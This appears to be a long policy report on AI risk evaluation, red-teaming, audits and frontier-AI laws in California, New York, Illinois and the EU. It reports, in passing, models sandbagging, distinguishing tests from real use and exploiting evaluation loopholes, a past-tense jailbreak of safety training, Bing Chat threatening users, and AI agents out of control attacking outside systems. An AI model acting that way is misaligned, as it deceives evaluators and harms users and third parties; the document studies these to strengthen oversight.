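Each link between a control and a risk means only that the control reduces the risk by more than a negligible amount. Eisenberg and colleagues did not estimate the size of the reduction, so red-teaming's eight links don't show that it reduces risk more than a control with one link. They tested the framework mainly by interviewing coworkers at their own company and call for more work with other businesses.

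The framework from Eisenberg and colleagues also doesn't show a business whether its staff carry out the controls. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) praises its practical detail but objects that a company can match a control to the right regulation while nobody enforces it. The paper proposes a complementary framework, so its objection isn't disinterested, but Eisenberg and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that using their controls does not guarantee compliance and that independent third-party evaluation "remains critical", but they leave that evaluation outside their framework.

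### How evaluations go wrong

The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues lists evaluation as a way to manage risk. It also lists flaws in evaluation as a source of risk, because a flawed test can lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

Many of the flaws concern benchmarks. If a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model may score well from memory. A translated copy of the test can have the same effect and is harder to detect. Users can also paste test questions into a released model, whose developer may later train on those conversations. Even a benchmark that hasn't leaked stops being useful when most models score near the maximum, because it no longer shows differences between them.

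Scores on safety benchmarks also tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one. AI judges have biases too, such as favoring longer answers or text they generated themselves.

Tests can also miss dangerous abilities for simpler reasons. Some abilities are very expensive to test for. A model may refuse a dangerous task because of its safety training even though it could complete it, and a tester might record the refusal as a lack of ability. The UK government's request that outside evaluators receive a version of the model without safety mitigations addresses part of this problem.

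The catalogue has three entries on how auditors can fail. The developer may choose auditors who are close to it or have a financial reason to keep quiet. Auditors may lack the expertise or staff for the risks in question, and so approve a system more broadly than their work supports. Even good auditors may be unable to publish what they find or get the company's staff to cooperate. Gipiškis and colleagues list a possible remedy for the first problem, giving early access to a group of auditors the developer did not select.

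They also suggest that red teams test the final version of a model, since late changes can introduce new weaknesses. Companies could use cheap, frequent benchmarks to decide when they need a more expensive red-team exercise. Another entry recommends setting precise goals for an audit, which makes the audit easier to carry out and its results clearer. But an audit with more precise goals may also leave more out. For example, an auditor told to check only for cyber risks could overlook the unexpected dangers that open-ended red-teaming is meant to find.

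The catalogue's chapter on evaluation lists 12 measures on benchmarking, four on red-teaming and two on auditing. Several of the benchmarking measures are ways to keep test questions out of training data.

Gipiškis and colleagues deliberately avoid saying when anyone should use the measures in their catalogue. Saeri and colleagues included the catalogue's entries in their count of 831 mitigations, so some of the 831 are descriptions of what a company could do rather than recommendations.

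### How well tests predict behaviour in use

The count uses the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as dangers from the most advanced models. For the second edition, in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They left the other subjects to other bodies, so the change doesn't mean tests for bias or privacy have become less important.

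The 2026 edition describes an "evaluation gap", in which a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. This is partly because tests often fail to measure what they are meant to measure. A model can score too high by finding shortcuts in multiple-choice questions, or too low by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

Models with good benchmark scores can also have problems that appear only in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models trained to sound warmer and more empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real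 medical interactions.

Testers also can't think of everything users will try. For example, researchers have got past safety training just by rewriting harmful requests in the past tense.

These examples show that tests can miss serious problems, but not how often. It therefore remains uncertain what share of dangerous models a test would catch, which is one of the two numbers that determine how much a test reduces risk in the earlier formula. That share may also be falling. Bengio and colleagues write that, since the first edition, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that a red team's failure to find problems doesn't show that the risk is low, especially if the team had little access or time.

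In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Bengio and colleagues describe audits broadly, as formal reviews, by insiders or outsiders, of a model's performance and effects or a company's compliance with standards and policies. They note that people often consider risk assessment more likely to find problems when it includes independent review. They do not recommend requiring such review, because the report leaves policy choices to governments. They also found little evidence on how well any of these practices work outside the laboratory.

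### Testing as a way to get evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that weak evidence about AI is a reason to require more testing now. They were responding to politicians, academics and investors who wanted strong proof of harm before governments imposed major new rules.

They argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers find some harms much easier to measure than others, and many depend on technology industry funding. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before it exploded on its tenth.

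Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Limited evidence can be a fair reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing information.

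They propose 15 goals for such rules, including that developers assess the risks of frontier systems and report the results, and that an independent third party do the same and publish its access, methods and findings. Developers would also have to document whether they offer legal protection to outside researchers who test their systems. The authorities would see these documents in full, with redacted versions available to the public.

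The rules would apply whatever the risk, and no test result would automatically stop a release. Casper and colleagues expect the pressure on companies to come from outsiders who read the documents. Companies now have a reason not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the record in court. They quote legal advice that warns engineers about this. If the law required a record, a company that found a danger and ignored it would leave proof that it knew. Courts could also compare its precautions with those of its competitors.

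This is mainly an argument about incentives, which could also have the opposite effect, since a company that has to report whatever it finds might look less hard. Independent assessment matters most here because an outsider who runs separate tests can find what the company chose not to look for. It would do little good if the developer could pick a lenient assessor, a failure that Gipiškis and colleagues list.

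Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that these duties would burden developers. They argue that process rules usually cost less than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to assess risks. This reply is stronger for those three companies than for smaller ones. Others worry that disclosure would lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and they don't think a democracy should protect itself from such information.

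In a February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions' rules against a set of goals, none fully required independent risk assessments. China, the European Union and South Korea partly required them, while Brazil, Canada, the UK and the US did not. Requirements for internal assessments were more common, and the EU and South Korea had full ones.

### Turning testing into grades

The AI Safety Index grades can embarrass companies that don't run tests, though the index has no power to require them. The edition included in the count graded six companies. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced a later edition covering eight. The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains.

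The Risk Assessment domain has six indicators on how companies' current flagship models are tested. Three cover the company's own work: whether it evaluates dangerous capabilities, how openly it describes its elicitation, and whether it runs human uplift trials, controlled experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm. The other three cover independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. Companies earn credit here only for assessments they have already carried out.

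Seven experts grade the domains they know best, and the Future of Life Institute averages their grades. In July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for Risk Assessment. OpenAI was slightly ahead because its evaluations were broader and its outside testing more varied. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts, so a C+ could mean good internal tests with little outside review, or the reverse. Testing has a limited effect on the overall grade, which is the average of the six domains. Improving from a C+ to an A in Risk Assessment would raise a company's overall score by about 0.3 points, or roughly one step on the letter scale.

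The other domains focus more on the company, covering its safety framework, legal structure, whistleblower protections and monitoring of models in internal use. Likewise, the institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before many employees have access to a model, and that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit.

In 2026 the institute also began asking companies about their connections to each outside evaluator, including financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence. Only five of the nine companies returned the survey. The institute cannot verify what companies report and must assume that official documents are truthful. A low grade may therefore reflect poor testing or only poor disclosure, and a company that exaggerated its testing could receive a higher grade than it deserved.

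Grades have not been enough to hold companies to their promises. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger limit. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting alternative in place. Nobody can tell whether companies would have retreated further without the Index.

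### Where the six documents disagree

These documents share other contributors besides Casper. Krueger, who co-wrote the paper on evidence-based policy, also grades companies for the Index. SaferAI supplied the indicators for the Index's domain on safety frameworks, and Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote SaferAI's own framework, led a chapter of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Because of this overlap, the documents' disagreements are more informative than another shared call for testing.

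| Document | Which risks? | What is examined? | When? | By whom? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | Known risks, plus new ones found by red teams | Models, safeguards and the company | During training and after release, with most preparation before training | The company, outside evaluators, and internal and external auditors | Stronger safeguards, or a halt until they are ready |
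| Gipiškis and colleagues | A broad catalogue, including failures of evaluation | Mostly models and test data | During development and before release | The company, or auditors it did not choose | Nothing prescribed |
| Eisenberg and colleagues | 50 risks to businesses and society | AI systems and how the business manages them | Before and after deployment | Mostly the business, with outside evaluation left to others | Depends on how the business sets up each control |
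| Casper and colleagues | Any risk | Frontier systems and the developer's practices | No fixed stage, with monitoring after deployment | The developer and an independent third party | Disclosure, and possible trouble in court |
| Future of Life Institute | Dangerous capabilities, current harms and existential risks | Flagship models and companies | Before release and during internal use | The company and outsiders, with experts grading their work | A lower grade |
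| Bengio and colleagues | Emerging risks from frontier AI | Models, systems and companies | Throughout a system's life | Insiders and outsiders | No recommendation |

The six documents differ most on whether anyone should require outside assessment. Casper and colleagues want governments to have the legal power to require it. Campos and colleagues include it in the framework they want developers to follow, but they argue for a legal role only in setting the risk tolerance. The Future of Life Institute gives companies better grades for it, Eisenberg and colleagues call it critical but leave it to others, and the remaining two documents only describe it. The six also differ on whether testing a model is enough. Campos and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute want somebody to examine how the company makes decisions, because a company can test a model well and still leave its managers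 free to ignore the results. Gipiškis and colleagues concentrate on the quality of the tests, and a developer could follow every entry in their chapter on evaluation without letting anyone examine how it decides to release a model.

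## What laws, codes and company policies require

Two of the 13 frameworks that Saeri and colleagues counted are legal texts: California's Senate Bill 1047 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. No company ever had to follow either version, because the governor had already vetoed the bill when they counted it, and they used the third draft of the code. California has since passed a narrower law, the EU has finished its code, and New York and Illinois have passed laws of their own.

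A law can require a developer to test its models, disclose the tests it has run, or submit to an outside audit. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, similarly distinguishes California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act, which generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, from Illinois, which adds independent verification. A company can fulfil one duty without the others. For example, it could honestly disclose that its tests were brief, or pass an audit that didn't include any testing of the model.

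### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have been the strictest of the American laws. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill would also have required an independent audit of compliance every year from 2026. CalMatters reported that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 because he thought it would curtail innovation, and that he set up a group of experts to advise on alternatives.

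The group recommended more transparency, and SB 53 mostly follows that advice. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", its own written rules for managing catastrophic risk, but doesn't require any particular test (signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, which safeguards it then applies, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results,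 and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

The company in the earlier example, whose new model might help criminals break into computer networks, would have to publish its method for deciding whether the model is too good at hacking, follow that method, and summarise the result at release. But the company chooses the method, so fifty practice break-ins would be enough if its framework called for fifty, and perhaps five would be enough if it called for five. The company could apparently comply without using outside evaluators, as long as it disclosed that it had used none.

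SB 53 prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A published promise to test is therefore more binding than it was when these frameworks were entirely voluntary.

Under SB 53, a developer can still change its framework, including by weakening its commitments, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause.

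SB 53 also covers models that a company uses but hasn't released. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the framework must address internal use separately. The company has to describe how it reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

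*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify their claims. The aim is to generate evidence for later policy, which is also why Casper and colleagues wanted process rules. The verification part of SB 53 seems much less developed than the trust part. Officials receive summaries and incident reports, but no independent auditor checks the developer's account. An August 2025 version of the bill, summarised by LegiPlex, still required annual audits by independent third parties, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill passed.

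### New York follows California, and Illinois adds an audit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up close to California's SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed the final version in March 2026. Davis Polk reports that from January 2027, frontier developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents. Like SB 53, the act does not require an independent audit.

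Illinois went further, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats most of SB 53's wording about frameworks and transparency reports. From January 2028, it also requires each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with those duties. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

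The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material departures and recommends improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its rules and given them enough power to do so. Few of the voluntary frameworks ask anyone to examine a company this closely.

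The act does not require the auditor to test a model. If the company's framework called for fifty practice break-ins, the auditor would check that staff ran all fifty and used the results as the framework specified. The auditor could report full compliance even if the break-ins were far too easy to reveal a dangerous model.

The audit provisions don't stop a release after a bad audit, either. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. If officials ask to see the report, the company may still black out trade secrets and other sensitive material. Casper and colleagues wanted the authorities to see such documents in full.

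Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the audit duty could apply to, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Bad publicity from an audit report will probably worry those developers more than the fine.

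### California's rules for auditors

California passed two more laws in September 2026, but both regulate auditors and do not require developers to hire one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 what an auditor must show to qualify as an "independent verification organization", a title for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Nobody has to use one of these organizations, or undergo an audit, to develop or run AI in California, according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

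The companion law sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines such an audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

A developer might still choose an audit because it could help in court. SB 813 makes an audit under recognised standards relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Companies most confident of avoiding lawsuits therefore have the least reason to pay for one.

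An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards, according to another California Assembly analysis. One set would have been used to judge whether a system met California's legal requirements, and the other whether it went substantially beyond them. The signed law has no commission. The agency will instead draw on existing standards and on working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

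The states' timetables don't align well. Illinois developers will need auditors from January 2028, a year before the deadline for California's registry, although Newsom has ordered agencies to implement both California laws faster. In Virginia, which is at an earlier stage, the legislature has asked a commission to study licensing for AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects a bill there in early 2027, according to its *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

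### The November recommendations

On 18 September 2026, after AI agents attacked outside companies' systems, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a second review of the state's safety laws. One idea for experts to consider was embedding a verification organisation inside each frontier company, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

The recommendations, released two months later, would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, replacing the companies' own. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

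Having outsiders test the models as well as check the company's records would fill the largest gap in the Illinois law. State standards would also prevent a developer from passing by setting itself an easy test. The recommendations include licences for auditors, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that officials might assign evaluators to companies. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days.

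Two years after vetoing a bill that would have required yearly audits, Newsom is now promoting continuous ones. But he is about to leave office, and the legislature has not acted on the recommendations. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the promise CalMatters quotes doesn't mention compulsory testing. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation on the company's behalf. He had earlier helped write *Trust but Verify* at the Carnegie Endowment.

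### What the EU's code asks for

The EU's AI Act requires testing more directly than any of the state laws do. Companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming). The act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois.

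The code of practice offers companies one way to meet this duty. The European Commission published the final text in July 2025, about four months after the draft that Saeri and colleagues counted. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

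Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The final code allows two exemptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a similar model that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also skip it if it looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

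Both exemptions are reasonable, but companies could come to rely on them, because the developer makes the first judgement about whether two models are similar and qualified evaluators are scarce. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, says the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations. NPR describes outside evaluation in the EU as recommended but not required. That is accurate for the act itself, but companies that sign the code make a firmer commitment.

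The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million, which is 100 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

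| Law | Status | Must the developer test? | Must it disclose tests? | Must it have an outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, by assessing risks | Partly | Yes, every year |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | As its own framework provides | Yes, in summary | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | As its own framework provides | Yes | No |
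| SB 315 (Illinois) | In force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | As its own framework provides | Yes, in summary | Yes, every year, of compliance |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Signed in September 2026, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | No | No | No, but auditors must register |
| AI Act and code (EU) | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes | Yes, mainly to the Commission | No, but signatories to the code need outside evaluators unless exempt |

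### Voluntary promises

The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments from AI companies to legal duties. In September 2026 President Trump unveiled a document signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. According to NPR, it signalled that the government would not regulate AI for now. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

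Under that wording, a company could keep the promise with either a full audit or a week's testing of one product, and the document sets no penalty for breaking it.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for more earlier that month, proposing that companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*.

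Voluntary testing can be rushed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate the company's Astra model before public release. It received four and narrowed its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, evaluations often need 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

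Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says AI companies can nearly dictate the terms of evaluations because only they can grant the access evaluators need. He wants laws that require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they should be, a demand the Illinois audit wouldn't meet.

Two government institutes, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST and Britain's AI Security Institute, also test models before release, with the developers' agreement. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators can only send prompts to a model and read its answers, but that in a few collaborations with government institutes, testers have also seen internal documents or the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

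Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing, while governments set minimum requirements and punish negligence. They argue that public agencies have trouble hiring and keeping enough specialists, and can't easily keep pace with new models. They also worry about concentrating too much power over AI in one institution. Some of the group are private assessors who would benefit from this arrangement, but financial auditing already divides the work this way.

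### The case for and against a federal mandate

The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports the bill and that Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, has called for a committee vote. Outside the US, nearly 30 countries support a joint statement in favour of independent AI evaluations.

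Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who warned about companies testing for show, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, cautions that an organisation is more likely to do the minimum if it commissions an assessment only because the law requires one. He adds that assessors may then find it harder to persuade its managers to make deeper changes.

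CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds the technical objection that evaluations are still unreliable and that people don't agree on which risks matter most. Ziosi describes the resulting dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait.

These objections are stronger against a law that names particular tests than against one that requires an independent assessor and lets the assessor choose the methods. They do little to support the present arrangement, in which the developer usually chooses both the assessor and the methods. A mandate could still produce audits that meet only the formal requirements, but evaluators would no longer depend on a company's goodwill for access.

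### Which risks the rules cover

A duty to test helps only with the risks it covers. Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover at least four categories:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons, fraud and large-scale disinformation.
- Unintended system behaviour, including accidents, misalignment and loss of control. An agent that permanently deletes important files is one example.
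- Information security, which covers theft or sabotage of models and leaks of research or user data.
- Emergent social phenomena, their term for harms that develop as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence, AI-induced psychosis and encouragement of self-harm.

They checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car crashes, and those that didn't cause very significant harm. They left out broader changes, such as the loss of human skills and economic upheaval, because these are hard to trace to one company's actions.

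Their comparison of existing rules dates from January 2026.

| Risk category | Company policies | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly included | Partly included | Fully included |
| Unintended system behaviour | Partly included | Partly included | Fully included |
| Information security | Fully included | Fully included | Fully included |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly included | Not included | Partly included |

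The wording of SB 53 explains most of the second column. The law covers only "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

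Emotional dependence falls outside this definition because it isn't on the list and because it harms people one at a time. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, the total would exceed the 50-death threshold, but the deaths would not have come from a single incident.

SB 53's definition only partly covers misuse. It includes a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, but an attack seems to fall outside it if a criminal closely directs the model at each step, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. In the running example, the company's staff worried about this kind of help to criminals. The company could test for it voluntarily, but SB 53 doesn't clearly require its framework to address it.

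The gap in coverage of unintended behaviour has already mattered. OpenAI's models were seriously out of control when they attacked Hugging Face. But SB 53 treats loss of control as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury, and its separate provision on deceptive models excludes some behaviour during evaluations. Newsom's September order asked the experts to consider widening the definition to include such incidents.

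The rating for information security looks too high. SB 53 requires companies to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) against theft and tampering. Its framework requirements don't mention user privacy or the theft of customer data, which Brundage and colleagues also include in this category.

Newer laws have changed little. New York's amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, so the shared ratings probably still apply. The Illinois General Assembly copied California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including its gaps. An Illinois auditor checking compliance with a company's catastrophic-risk duties will have no reason to ask whether its chatbot leaves lonely users worse off.

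SB 813 and AB 1405 cover more than catastrophic risk. A covered audit can check compliance with any relevant state law. California now has a law on companion chatbots used by children, which requires crisis protocols for suicide and self-harm, parental controls, and notices when somebody switches safety settings off. An auditor could therefore examine a social harm that the frontier laws leave out, but only if a company chose to commission the audit.

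The final EU code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation overlaps with some social harms, but a user can become dependent on a chatbot that nobody designed or used to manipulate people. The rating "partly included" therefore seems right.

California's November recommendations would not close the gap, since they deal only with catastrophic risk. Their co-authors argue that once the state has a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risk, it will be easier to evaluate models for other harms, CalMatters reports. That may be true of the licensing and the rules on access, but the expertise is harder to transfer. According to guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, described by Jefferson Public Radio, a proper evaluation may need specialists in fields as different as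 cybersecurity and mental health. A team that can judge fifty practice break-ins may know very little about teenagers who confide in a chatbot.

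## What pre-deployment tests and red-teaming can and cannot establish

Laws and codes that call for testing leave most of the test design to the developer or its evaluators. A statement that a model "passed" therefore means little unless readers know how the testers measured a real-world danger and how they drew a conclusion from the score.

### A capability evaluation, step by step

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer should disclose about each test of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Most of the list would apply equally well to a cyber evaluation such as the fifty practice break-ins. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the list with three model reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. McCaslin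 and Righetti worked on both papers, so they were grading companies against their own standard, which did not exist when the companies wrote the reports, though they invited the companies to dispute the grades. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report probably disclosed less.

An evaluation is a proxy for a threat that nobody can safely test directly. A full specification of the threat names the attacker, the attacker's goal, and which part of the work the model would make easier. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. If the group's main obstacle is laboratory technique, a test of laboratory troubleshooting is much more relevant than a test of textbook biology. For the break-ins, the company would have to decide whether it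 was worried about amateurs who could not otherwise hack anything, or about professionals who could attack more targets. A test of fifty easy break-ins might show that the model helps amateurs but reveal little about how much it helps professionals.

The specification then states how many tasks there are, who wrote them, what form the answers take, and what a typical task looks like. None of the three reports included a sample question. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether answering them required factual knowledge or planning. Companies have good reasons to keep such questions secret, since publishing them could help an attacker or let the answers leak into training data. McCaslin and colleagues suggest printing one example with the dangerous parts blacked out.

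The number of tasks limits how precise the result can be. A model that completes 30 of the 50 break-ins scores 60%, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks runs from roughly 46% to 72%. A company with a threshold of 65% could not tell from this test whether the model's success rate was above or below it.

The answer format can also affect whether a test distinguishes between models. OpenAI's report included a test of virology troubleshooting in which the model picks one correct answer from several, and o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later tried both models on a harder version that requires identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between models at that level, although OpenAI had also used an early set of questions that differed slightly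 from the final one.

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to elicit it, or that active safeguards interfered. To rule out the last two, a report would need to give the exact version of the model, the safeguards switched on during the test, the tools and prompts the testers used, and how many attempts the model had. None of the three reports described its elicitation in full. Some of these details take only a few sentences to report. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic disclosed that both companies had worked through a programming interface, that each had relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other, and that OpenAI's o3-pro was left out because Anthropic's tools could not run it.

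The rule for scoring repeated attempts can change a test result several times over. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. The agent succeeded in about 20% of all attempts, solved 35% of the tasks at least once, and solved 8% every time. A report that gave just one of these figures without its scoring rule could make the agent look weak or fairly strong. If people or other AI models grade the answers, readers also need to know how often the graders agree.

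A developer interprets a score by comparing it with a threshold, ideally one set before the test. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test that is much easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert troubleshooting skills, but one that scores higher may or may not have them, so the developer has to test it further. A threshold can therefore be good at ruling out a danger and poor at confirming it, or the reverse, and a full report would explain which.

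Human scores help readers judge whether a threshold is sensible. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how dangerous it might be. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. On one of the six, however, the experts took a harder version than the model did, which makes the model look better than it should.

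Finally, the developer draws a conclusion about the model's abilities or risk. A full specification would state what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. None of the three companies gave concrete conditions under which it would change its conclusion, so readers can't tell whether any test result would have changed it.

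Seven of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted were not met by any report, even in part. The companies had different gaps, though, so each could improve by copying the others. That was in 2025, but in September 2026 Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now".

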